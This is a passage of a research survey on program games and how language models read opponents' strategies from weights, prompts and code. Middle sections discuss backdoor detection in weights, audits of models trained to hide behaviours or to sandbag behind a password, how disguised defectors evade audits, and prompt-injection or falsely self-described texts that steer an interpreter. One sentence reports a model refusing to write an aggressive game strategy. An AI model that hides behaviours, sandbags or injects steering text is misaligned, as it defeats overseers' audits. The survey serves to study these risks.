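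Obfuscation didn't reduce the model's accuracy. On the six machines that existed in all three versions, the model recovered 16 of 18 from canonical weights and 18 of 18 from each of the obfuscated and trained versions. The trained result is the most relevant to real opponents, but Crayton confirmed only up to a fixed number of rounds that each source network followed its intended machine. If a trained network departed from the machine after that, a reply describing the intended machine would still count as correct.

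### Asking the network instead

A player who can run the network can use an older method to recover its strategy. Crayton's baseline runs the network on a limited number of test histories, or probes, and searches for a machine that fits its outputs. Given the number of states, the baseline recovered 1 of 8 machines with 4 probes, 5 with 16, 6 with 64 and all 8 with 256.

Crayton notes that a stronger method exists. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted state machines from recurrent networks with a learning procedure that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It works as follows:

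1. Ask what the network does after various histories.
2. Treat histories as the same state if the network responds identically to everything that the tests add to them.
3. Build a machine from these states and ask whether it is equivalent to the network.
4. If it isn't, use a history on which the two differ to find a missing state, and repeat.

The number of questions grows only moderately with the size of the machine if someone can answer the question in step 3. A player usually has nobody to ask, so it can test more histories instead. A machine that matches all of the tested histories may still be wrong about longer ones.

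Running 256 probes on networks this small takes almost no computation, while the language model typically used several thousand tokens of reasoning per reply. Reading weights would be more valuable against an opponent that recognises probes. Crayton's networks can't recognise probes, because their only input is the opponent's moves.

### Writing a reply and finding a fault

Knowing an opponent's strategy is useful only if a player can work out how to respond. Crayton tested whether the model could do this by describing a population of possible opponents in English, with a probability for each, and asking for the best policy against them. After every round the game continues with probability 0.9. The player has to infer which opponent it faces from that opponent's moves.

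Suppose, with the standard payoffs, that half of the opponents always defect and half play grim. If each round is weighted by the chance that the game reaches it, always cooperating earns an average of 1.5 per round and always defecting earns 1.2. The best policy earns 1.95. It cooperates in the first round, when the opponent's move shows which type it is, then keeps cooperating with grim and defects against the others.

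Software can calculate such an optimum exactly, because only a limited number of situations can arise. Crayton's measure of failure is

$$\rho = \frac{V^* - V}{V^* - V_{\text{const}}},$$

where $V$ is the value of the submitted policy, $V^*$ the optimum and $V_{\text{const}}$ the value of the better of the two policies that never change action. An optimal policy scores 0 and the better constant policy scores 1. Success required matching the optimum to within a billionth.

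The model had to answer each of 20 problems in three formats. In 17 of them, no well-known strategy was optimal:

| Answer | Optimal in all 20 problems | Optimal in the 17 without a well-known solution |
|---|---|---|
| State machine, which software turns into weights | 20 | 17 |
| Only the weights that are not zero | 18 | 15 |
| Every weight in full | 13 | 10 |
| Baseline: best well-known strategy | 3 | 0 |
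| Baseline: evolutionary search with 10,000 exact evaluations | 0 | 0 |

The model could always find the right policy, and its failures came from writing out long lists of numbers. Crayton cautions that the sample is too small to establish the differences between the formats.

The model did much worse at finding faults. Crayton took optimal networks, changed the action in one state, and asked the model to say when the network first goes wrong and to repair it. The intended repair changes 2 of the 1,218 weights. The model repaired the network in 4 of 18 replies and located the fault in 5, but did both in only 2. Its typical patch changed one weight. The prompt had described the network as "changed in one output". When Crayton reworded it, the typical patch grew to two weights, but only 2 of 18 replies repaired the network. An evolutionary search with 10,000 evaluations repaired 1 of 6 networks.

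Finding such a fault involves reading what the network does, working out what it should do, and comparing the two. The model did the first two very well as separate tasks. A player in a program game also has to combine steps like these, by reading the opponent and then choosing a strategy in response. Crayton's experiments never test that combination, because the opponents in the writing task are described in English. The experiments also cover only one language model, with three replies per problem in most tasks, and networks far smaller than those people use in practice.

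### Naming what a network was trained to do

Crayton's study followed a more widely discussed demonstration on larger networks. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell what a network was trained to do from its raw weights. Astra received 17,253 weights, with no tools, and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It also identified the networks for Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, and the shapes drawn by three image-generating networks of 23,824 weights.

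Takehi and colleagues graded much more loosely than Crayton, who reports that they looked for a keyword, such as the game's name, in a free-text answer. Astra named all three shapes correctly but drew them as outlines, although the networks produce filled shapes. This error doesn't affect the result of the keyword test. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) points out that the reading results rest on four and three correct answers, and that the prompt labelled the game networks' inputs by role, for example as obstacles or reward targets.

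Astra also repaired a network of 171,664 weights that had to back a car up before jumping a ramp. The network had failed every time, but it succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes after Astra edited 3.5% of its weights. This result is not directly comparable with Crayton's 4 of 18, because Astra received the network's score and a recording of a failed attempt, while Crayton's model received neither and had to find a much subtler fault.

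*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* confirms that models can name a game from a network's weights. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 cases, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But most of the information comes from the input weights. Each input corresponds to a square on the board and a kind of object, and training leaves its weights small if that object never appears on that square. A person can therefore also see a paddle's row or a maze's corridors in a simple heatmap of these weights.

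The researchers then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. In every run Astra worked out where things were on the board, but it mostly missed what the actions did. In a Whac-A-Mole game, for instance, it found the nine holes and named the game, but thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to stand still to whack the mole, and Astra thought the player avoids this action.

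A player in a program game already knows which game the opponent's network plays but needs the rule that turns inputs into actions. Astra was weakest at recovering this rule.

Small trials can also make weaker models look better than they are. In Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, a model running on a laptop named three of the four games, after 46 to 65 minutes of reasoning each. In 132 runs in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, the same model was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% when given shuffled weights.

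Readers also fill gaps with what they expect to find. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. The model correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal pictures. But it also answered CIFAR-10 for networks trained on pictures of fast food, and said a network for satellite photos classified animals.

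Ahmed then took a CIFAR-10 network and changed which output stood for which class. The model still found the group of related outputs, but it assumed the usual class order and got every pair it interpreted wrong. A reader that makes similar assumptions might recognise the general structure of tit for tat in an opponent's network but miss a small change that makes the strategy exploitable or hostile.

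### Networks that are easy to read

The author of a network can make it much easier to read. Astra can write a network for Breakout directly, without training, and *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* describes how two models translated one of these networks back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both of the resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

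Only 815 of the written network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and its units act like on/off switches. A network trained by reinforcement learning uses nearly all of its weights. When the models translated weaker networks by other authors, including one that scored 1 point, the resulting programs again matched the networks in every state tested, so the translations reproduced flaws too.

A player who wants an opponent to understand its network could therefore submit one whose weights were written rather than trained, which would be a neural version of what Critch and colleagues call legible cooperation. But this works best for strategies that could have been written as ordinary code. Astra's written networks for recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious set of rules, averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. When ordinary code can express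 the strategy, it is also the better choice, since every model's Python programs scored higher than its networks.

### Readers trained on weights

Large networks have too many weights for a general-purpose model to read as text, so researchers have trained specialized models to interpret weights. Much of the early work that Han and colleagues survey aimed to find similar models or predict how well a network performs, but a player couldn't learn from either whether the opponent cooperates.

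Some newer tools come closer to reading a strategy from weights. Ahmed describes Weight Oracles, language models fine-tuned to read raw weights while ordinary code does part of the calculation. They predicted the outputs of small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. A tool like this could show what a network does with a given input, but running the network would show the same thing.

Another approach interprets only the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. This suits players who have each fine-tuned the same open model, since they already share the original weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a small set of extra weights. When they attach these to a fine-tuned model, the model describes how fine-tuning changed it. They report that models accurately described hidden behaviours and newly learned facts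 in two small-scale settings.

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, object that such methods work only in narrow areas and readily invent descriptions for changes that contain no information. They trained a reader for changes to Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, in these steps:

1. Train a copy of the model on questions and answers that teach it one fact or one habit.
2. Subtract the original weights, which leaves only the change.
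3. Add the change to the reader, which started as another copy of the same model, and ask it what it has learned, without hinting at the topic.
4. Calculate how to adjust the reader so that the right description becomes more likely, remove the change, and only then make the adjustment.

In some training rounds the change was zero or random, and the correct answer was that the reader had learned nothing. These rounds were meant to discourage the reader from making up answers.

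The resulting reader is still far too unreliable for a game. Chen and colleagues had it write 100 descriptions of each new change and had another model judge them. At least one description was right for 16% of the habits and 2% of the facts. A player would also have to know which of the 100 to believe. These changes came from straightforward training, whereas an opponent could train its model to leave misleading traces.

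### Searching for a planted behaviour

A hostile author could submit a network that cooperates in every test and defects when it sees a particular word. Security researchers call this a backdoor and the word its trigger. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Astra searched for backdoors in the weights of small language models, without running the models or using code.

Astra received two models with 190 million weights, one of which produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. When the researchers mixed the poisoned examples throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs. When they added the examples at the end, it succeeded in 7 of 10, which is weak evidence of any ability. It never found the keyword or worked out its effect.

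The researchers also gave Astra pairs of small modifications to a model with 800 million weights. When one modification made the model lie or run a scam all the time, Astra identified it in 23 of 32 cases. When one contained a backdoor, Astra identified it in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing. Systems that read weights better may improve on this, but cryptography can make some hidden behaviours infeasible to find by inspection.

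A related problem is to tell a network that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't show it. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested this by asking models which faults an edit to the weights could repair. A small edit can remove an obstacle to an ability the network already has, but it can't add knowledge the network never learned. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, the same as random guessing, although they scored between 0.66 and 0.74 on ordinary weight-reading tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 on the ordinary tasks but 0.26 on this test.

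### Audits with more than the weights

Auditors of large models usually run them as well. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, then trained it further not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

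In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for human auditors to examine. Two of the models performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, a team of three or four people, had 160 working hours to find the two underperforming models, then another 80 hours in which they could also retrain the models.

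| Audit | What the auditors could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat | 35.5% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus a helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Prompts, transcripts and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
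| Taylor and colleagues | Retraining as well | 2 of 5 |

Tools that use a model's internal activity helped the agent surprisingly little. They raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might gain more from the same tools.

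In the human audit, measurements of internal activity correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits. Retraining worked better. Training on a single correct example restored an underperforming model's full ability, although it sometimes improved harmless models too. This technique probably wouldn't work for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a model can answer hard questions after one example, it already had the ability, but almost any network could learn to output "cooperate" or "defect", so retraining wouldn't reveal what it was going to do in the game.

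None of these studies of weight reading or auditing has two players exchange networks, read them and then play. Hutter's LOLA learners come closest, because each can see the other's four probabilities. The effect of a reader's mistakes on play therefore has to be calculated.

If disguised defectors escaped detection as often as the hidden behaviours in Sheshadri and colleagues' audit, an auditor limited to chat would miss 64.5% of them. A defector would then expect a payoff of $1 + 4(0.645) = 3.58$, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. With the best tool, the miss rate falls to 42% and the defector's expected payoff to 2.68, so honest cooperation would yield more as long as false alarms stayed below about 25%. The audit doesn't show how often false alarms occur, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour.

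A defector would also choose the most effective disguise. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations on the two groups of models that learned from documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its success rate on the two that learned from examples must average about 31%. A defector trained on examples would expect a payoff of about 3.7.

Before Taylor and colleagues' human auditors could retrain the models, they missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. If two honest players relied on readers that accused every cooperator, both would defect and each get a payoff of 1.

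## Strategies stated in ordinary language

A network's weights are hard to interpret because, unlike a prompt, they weren't written for a reader. An opponent can usually read a prompt in a minute, but a language model still has to work out what the instructions require against that particular opponent, and the instructions may not determine which action to take.

### The prompt game

In a prompt game, players 1 and 2 submit texts $t_1$ and $t_2$. The organiser supplies a text $r$ with the rules and one interpreter model $M$, which is part of both players' programs. The interpreter chooses the actions in two separate calls:

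$$a_1 \sim M(r, t_1, t_2), \qquad a_2 \sim M(r, t_2, t_1).$$

In each call, the interpreter follows the text that comes right after the rules and treats the last text as information about the opponent. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that the two calls return "cooperate". With the standard payoffs, player 1 expects

$$U_1 = 1 + 4q_2 - q_1(1 + q_2).$$

For any fixed $q_2$, player 1 does best with $q_1 = 0$, which is the usual argument for defecting. But when player 1 rewrites $t_1$, $q_2$ can also change, because the interpreter reads the new text in player 2's call too. All cooperation in a prompt game depends on this effect of $t_1$ on $q_2$.

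The two calls can't run each other forever, because each is a single reply of limited length. The interpreter only reads the opponent's text and predicts what it will lead to, and that prediction can be wrong.

### Equilibrium between prompts that nobody else reads

A similar-looking game comes from Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*. Its two players, an attacker $A$ and a defender $D$, choose prompts $x$ and $y$, and each player's own language model turns the prompt into action probabilities:

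$$\mu_A(a) = \mathbb{P}^A_{\text{LLM}}[a \mid I_A, x, \theta], \qquad \mu_D(d) = \mathbb{P}^D_{\text{LLM}}[d \mid I_D, y, \delta].$$

Here $\theta$ and $\delta$ stand for the two models, and $I_A$ and $I_D$ for what each player knows, such as a defender's system logs. A pair of prompts is an LLM-Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own prompt.

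Zhu's players don't see each other's prompts. Even if the defender's information $I_D$ included the attacker's prompt, the equilibrium condition would hold $I_D$ fixed when the attacker considered a new prompt, so the defender couldn't respond to the change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player therefore prefers the prompt that makes its model defect most often.

However, the model may not fully obey the prompt. Suppose no available prompt gets either model to cooperate less than 20% of the time. If both players choose a prompt that produces 20% cooperation, each has an expected payoff of 1.56, compared with 1 if both models obeyed perfectly. Zhu shows that, against a given opponent, a player who can act only through prompts never does better than one who can choose any mix of actions, but in this example both players are restricted and both earn more as a result.

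Zhu also proves that an equilibrium exists when each side has a finite list of prompts and may choose among them at random. The same argument applies to the prompt game if prompts have a maximum length. The result is weak, because two prompts with instructions to defect unconditionally are already an equilibrium if the interpreter follows them.

### Bylaws

When they wrote about institutions, Critch, Dennis and Russell had in mind a related case, in which one company reads another's bylaws before dealing with it. Bylaws are also rules in ordinary language that someone else has to apply. But the people who apply them usually work for the company and can ask the other side what a clause means. If the two sides disagree, a court can decide, and its decision narrows the meaning of the clause for everyone afterwards.

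A one-shot prompt game has no court and no chance to ask questions. But prompt writers, unlike companies, can run the interpreter on a draft a thousand times and count how often it cooperates with each likely opponent. The results of Critch and colleagues rarely apply in either case, because a DUPOC program can prove something about an opponent only if the opponent's rules determine its action exactly, and few bylaws or prompts do.

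### One sentence against four opponents

Consider this text: "Cooperate with anyone whose policy would cooperate with this one." It sounds like a complete strategy.

The sentence doesn't determine what to do against an exact copy. Player 1 should cooperate if player 2 would, and player 2 should cooperate if player 1 would, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the instructions. FairBot avoids this circularity by sometimes cooperating without checking its opponent, and DUPOC avoids it through Löb's theorem, but the sentence has no such mechanism, so the choice is left to the interpreter. If the interpreter cooperates with probability $q$ in each call, each player's expected payoff is $1 + 3q - q^2$, which is 2.89 when $q$ is 0.9 and 2.25 when $q$ is 0.5.

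A paraphrase such as "I work with players who would work with me, and with nobody else" is circular in the same way and adds another difficulty. "This one" in the original could mean these exact words or any policy with the same meaning. If it means the exact words, the interpreter can't be sure that a player who cooperates with the original would treat the paraphrase the same way. The two calls also contain different instructions, so one may return "cooperate" and the other "defect", which gives the cooperator 0 and the defector 5.

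Now suppose the opponent submits a vague promise that mentions no action: "We believe in fairness and look forward to good relations with like-minded partners." To apply the original sentence, the interpreter has to guess what it would do if it received the vague text as instructions. Suppose it cooperates 80% of the time when applying the original sentence and 60% of the time when applying the vague text. The vague player's expected payoff is then 3.12, and the other player's is 2.12. The vague player gets more than the 3 from mutual cooperation because the other player cooperates more often than it does.

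The defector's text is "always defect", so its policy wouldn't cooperate and the condition fails. The sentence containing the condition doesn't specify what the interpreter should do in that case. Most readers would assume "and otherwise defect", but a careful author would write it down.

An author can also break the circle by adding a tie-break, such as "if both texts allow mutual cooperation, cooperate". This settles the games against the copy and the paraphrase, but it also means cooperating with texts that are too vague to rule out mutual cooperation.

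### The Open Strategy Dictator Game

The Open Strategy Dictator Game is a small public tournament in which entrants submit prompts of up to a few paragraphs as their programs. In each round, one entry is the "dictator" and divides 60 units between itself and a recipient, which has no move. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, reads both texts and determines the division that the dictator's strategy implies. The tournament is a round robin, and each entry plays both roles.

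Players have a reason to cooperate because their utility is logarithmic in the amount they receive. If two entries each act as dictator once, they get 60 units each whether both always split or both always keep everything, so cooperation would gain them nothing if utility were simply the number of units. The table uses $\ln(1 + \text{units})$ as the utility because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and it lists Player 1's total first.

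| | Player 2 splits | Player 2 keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 splits | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.54 |
| Player 1 keeps everything | 7.54, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Keeping everything is better whatever the other player does, yet both do better if both split.

The organiser ran an example tournament with six entries and published the decisions, some with the interpreter's full reasoning. Two of the entries ignore the opponent: "friend-to-all" always splits equally and "tiger" always takes everything. The other four set conditions:

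- "Conditional-cooperator" splits with conditional cooperators, under a broad definition that allows for paraphrase, and treats plausible ambiguity as a yes.
- "Hard-line" gives nothing to selfish strategies or to overly generous ones.
- "Intelligence" splits with players whose choice as dictator depends in a non-trivial way on the recipient's strategy.
- "Anti-exploiter" splits with any strategy that would share with more than its own copies and that someone could call kind, cooperative or generous.

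The totals below exclude games between an entry and its own copy. They are a new calculation from the published decisions and the two fixed strategies, using the same utility formula as before.

| Entry | Splits with | Total units | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-cooperator | All but friend-to-all and tiger | 330 | 32.26 |
| Hard-line | All but friend-to-all and tiger | 330 | 32.26 |
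| Intelligence | All but friend-to-all and tiger | 330 | 32.26 |
| Anti-exploiter | All but tiger | 300 | 31.58 |
| Tiger | Nobody | 330 | 23.99 |
| Friend-to-all | Everybody | 180 | 20.60 |

Tiger ties for first place when scores are counted in plain units, but scoring by the logarithm puts it well behind the four conditional entries. Those four all split with one another, although no two of them use the same wording. CliqueBot would have defected in all of those games. Anti-exploiter comes fourth only because it splits with friend-to-all, as *Round 33* records, while the three entries above it take all 60 units from friend-to-all, which would have shared with anyone.

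Claude's reasoning as the interpreter shows how it handled circular conditions. In *Round 3*, hard-line was the dictator and conditional-cooperator the recipient. Hard-line counts any strategy that won't split with it as selfish, so Claude had to predict what conditional-cooperator would do. That depended on whether hard-line is a conditional cooperator, which depended on how hard-line treats players like conditional-cooperator. Claude resolved this by judging hard-line on its general rule, without working out what hard-line would do in this pairing. Claude then split equally, as it did in *Round 1*, where the roles were reversed.

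In round 8, hard-line's text supports two different actions. It begins with the principle that hard-line splits only if splitting is both necessary and sufficient to make the other player split with it. It ends with a decision procedure that splits with every strategy that is generous only to cooperative ones. Anti-exploiter passes the procedure on a lenient reading. It probably fails the principle, because hard-line shares with other entries anyway and would still look cooperative to anti-exploiter if it gave anti-exploiter nothing. Claude never mentioned the principle and split 30–30. If it had applied the principle, hard-line would have kept 60 units and anti-exploiter would have received none.

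The example shows little about how reliable the interpreter is. Each pairing has only one published decision in each direction, so readers can't tell whether Claude would split with anti-exploiter every time or six times in ten. The six texts also differ in obvious ways, and none of the conditional entries is a disguised defector.

### Texts that steer their reader

One reader of the tournament's announcement objected that it would turn into a contest in adversarial prompt-writing, "accidentally or otherwise". The reader expected the most successful entry to be a text that gets any model reading it to favour its author, whatever the opponent's strategy, and suggested going back to programs, which could examine or run each other. The organiser replied that people review the entries by hand and reject clear attempts at prompt injection, which is text that a model should treat as information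 but that contains instructions for it. According to a further reply, programs had proved unworkable because it is too hard to write one that can analyse another as complex as itself. FairBot avoids that difficulty by running its opponent instead of analysing it.

The objection is serious for the theory because the interpreter in a prompt game reads both texts as one stream, so player 2's text can in effect rewrite player 1's program. When CliqueBot compares two files, by contrast, nothing in the opponent's file can change how the comparison works. If a text defects and gets the opponent's call to cooperate with probability $s$, its author expects a payoff of $1 + 4s$. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium if some permitted text can do this more than half the time.

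Steering also removes a guarantee that players have with ordinary code, where submitting DefectBot always earns a payoff of at least 1. Submitting the text "always defect" guarantees the same payoff only if no opponent's text can steer the interpreter into cooperating.

Review by hand helps against crude attacks. If a text that steers perfectly earns 5, and its author gets nothing when it is rejected, the author gains by submitting it only if reviewers catch fewer than two in five such texts. But reviewers also have to catch the best-disguised attacks, which may contain no visible command. An author who tries fifty wordings and keeps the one that scores highest may end up with a phrase that sways the interpreter for reasons nobody understands, including the author. A false self-description is even harder to reject. An author could describe an entry as a conditional cooperator, in the exact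 words that other entries test for, and then add a condition that no opponent meets. Reviewers would have to work out the strategy themselves to notice the deception. When deployed agents meet outside a tournament, there may be no reviewer.

The organiser already separates information from instructions to some extent. The prompt in *Round 1* presents the recipient's strategy as numbered lines of data and tells the model to follow only the dictator's strategy. The example tournament includes a mild test of this separation. Friend-to-all's text wasn't written to steer the model, but it includes a finished answer in the required format that gives each side 30 units. When friend-to-all was the recipient in *Round 18*, Claude didn't copy that answer and kept all 60 units for conditional-cooperator.

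Better separation of instructions from data could in principle stop commands embedded in an opponent's text, but it can't stop false descriptions. A conditional strategy has to let the opponent's text influence its decision, since otherwise it would treat every opponent alike.

A stricter design would have one model read the opponent's text and return only "cooperator" or "defector", and leave the rest to ordinary code. For an assistant that handles email, this kind of restriction prevents a lot of damage, because a hostile message can't make the assistant send files to a stranger. It helps less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the attacker only wants to change that one word.

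Running the opponent's text answers more of the objection. Since the organiser supplies the interpreter, player 1 can submit FairBot, which calls $M(r, t_2, t_1)$ and copies the resulting action, however player 2 describes the strategy in $t_2$. If player 2 writes a text that praises cooperation but contains an instruction to defect, FairBot also defects, except in the ε case. This design loses much of the appeal of prompts, because player 1's strategy is now a few lines of code.

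### Turning prose into Python

Players can also settle the meaning of a text before the game by converting it into code. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. They asked two 2024 models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write strategies in prose with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. ChatGPT-4o then turned every strategy, including Claude's, into a Python function. There were 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt style, giving 450 programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. The programs received only the history of moves, not each other's text, so this was not a program game.

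Willis and colleagues chose prose because earlier work found that language models play badly when they pick one move at a time and can fail to notice even an opponent who mirrors them. Converting the prose to code lets people inspect and test a strategy before using it.

They checked whether the strategies written for each attitude behaved as intended. With the basic prompt and no noise, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26–30% of their moves, while its cooperative strategies almost always cooperated with each other. This shows that the programs kept the broad intention of the prose, but not that any one program does what its prose describes. They note that they can't guarantee that every aggressive strategy behaves aggressively.

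Some of the loss comes from vague words such as "often" or "too many", which the converter must replace with numbers. For example, a hypothetical strategy might retaliate "if the opponent defects too often" in the matches where noise flips each move with a probability of 10%. A limit of 5% of moves and a limit of 20% both fit that description. With the 5% limit, the program will punish an opponent who always tries to cooperate, but with the 20% limit it almost never will.

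When a program had a bug, the researchers fixed it by hand if the intention was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated another. The sample therefore leans toward prose that is easy to convert into code. Because ChatGPT-4o did all the converting, a weakness in Claude's programs could come from the strategies Claude wrote or from how ChatGPT-4o converted them. A direct test of whether a program matches its prose would give a model the prose and a set of histories, ask for the next move each time, and compare its answers with the program's moves.

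### Opponents' code or a description of it

If a strategy exists as code, a player could show its opponent either the code or a summary in English. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, compared the two in repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 throws per match. Their method builds up a collection of programs:

1. Calculate an equilibrium mix of the programs in the collection.
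2. Tell a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the programs in that mix and ask for a Python program that beats it.
3. Test the new program against the mix. While it is losing, return the score to the model and ask for a revision, up to ten times.
4. Add the program to the collection and start again, for 20 rounds in all.

In step 2 the model received either the opponents' source code or descriptions of how they behave. The researchers then tested the final mix against 43 programs from international rock-paper-scissors competitions. The aggregate score is the mix's average result against those programs minus its loss to the opponent it did worst against. The figures are averages over five runs.

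| What the model received | Average result | Loss to worst opponent | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with revisions | 159.8 ± 7.7 | 37.7 ± 10.6 | 122.1 ± 9.8 |
| Descriptions, with revisions | 99.3 ± 29.9 | 31.6 ± 12.4 | 67.7 ± 21.4 |
| Descriptions, no revisions | 130.2 ± 15.4 | 66.7 ± 25.9 | 63.5 ± 11.4 |

When revisions were allowed, code had a higher aggregate score than descriptions, and the error ranges were far apart. The whole advantage came from winning more on average, since the loss to the worst opponent was about the same. Results with descriptions also varied much more from run to run, possibly because the quality of the summaries varied.

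This is only indirect evidence about reading an opponent. The model had not read about the 43 test programs, so the score measures how well the resulting strategies do against unfamiliar opponents. The version with code showed the model only the five opponents with the most weight in the mix, and that selection may itself have helped. Rock-paper-scissors is also a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A good one-line description might be enough to tell whether an opponent cooperates, since that takes much less detail than predicting its next throw.

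### Changes of wording and language

Two texts with the same meaning can lead a model to act differently. Some of the evidence comes from Willis and colleagues, who asked for strategies using three styles of prompt. The basic style described the game directly. The second had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The third had the model plan for a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and then adapt its plan to the game.

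With noise, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.07 per round against each other in the basic style and 2.51 when they began as plans for a real situation. Without noise, the style also affected which attitude took over when successful strategies spread through a population. Populations that started with eight aggressive ChatGPT-4o players out of twelve became entirely aggressive in 66% of runs with the basic style and 35% with the real-world one. Planning in two steps may account for part of these differences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

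One of the real-world situations originally involved academic scientists who could share their findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for this situation. The refusals stopped when the researchers moved a similar situation to commercial engineering.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that the language of the prompt sometimes affected play as strongly as the choice of model. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, in English and in Vietnamese. The models also played differently when all the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were ten times larger or smaller, although this does not change any player's best choice.

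Their account of the Prisoner's Dilemma describes option A as defection, but the baseline payoff table makes it the cooperative choice. Any claim about which language made the models more cooperative therefore needs care, though any difference between the languages remains under either labelling.

In a prompt game, the wording of the rules $r$ can affect both players' actions, as can the wording of their own prompts. An organiser who translates the rules, or states the payoffs in cents instead of dollars, may change $q_1$ and $q_2$ even if neither player submits a new prompt. Players can test for this in advance by running the interpreter on several dozen paraphrases of their prompt, each against several paraphrases of a likely opponent's prompt. If the cooperation rate varies widely, the action depends on phrasing that the opponent has no reason to think important.

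## Language models that write and read strategies as code

The wording of a prompt can change an action because a language model interprets it during the game. A player can avoid this by having the model write an ordinary Python program beforehand and submitting only the program. The model may be opaque and its instructions private, but neither is used during the game. An opponent only has to work out what the program does, because any instruction to cheat can affect play only through the code.

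The drawback is that the program runs without the model. A language model can read an unfamiliar program and work out roughly how it behaves. A page of Python can compare texts, run the opponent's program or search it for certain words, but it has no general understanding of code. The program could call a language model during the game, but then the opponent would have to predict that model as well.

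A model can read the opponent's code before it writes its own program, or the finished program can read the opponent's code during the game. Program equilibrium depends on reading during the game. CliqueBot deters defection because it responds to whatever program the opponent submits. A model that sees an opponent's finished program in advance, and finds that it always cooperates, can write DefectBot and get a payoff of 5.

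### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (NeurIPS 2025) tested how well language models read strategies and then had models write them. The reading test, SPARC, uses 239 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies from Axelrod, a public Python library. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 of them make random choices. The model is shown one program and answers yes or no to whether that program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the program gives the correct answer.

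A model might recognise a strategy by its name instead of following its logic, so the test has two harder versions. The masked version has no comments and replaces the names of classes, the main units of these programs, with meaningless ones. The obfuscated version replaces the names of functions and variables too, although traces of the original strategy name remain in about 2% of programs. These are some of the scores:

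| Model | How it answers | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reasons by default | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasons by default | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | Immediately | 80.1% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K2 | After reasoning | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Immediately | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | After reasoning | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
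| Mistral Small | Immediately | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small | After reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Names evidently have little effect on the best models' scores. o4-mini's scores on original and masked code differ by about one program, and obfuscation lowers its score by about nine programs. Reasoning before answering helps much more, especially for weaker models.

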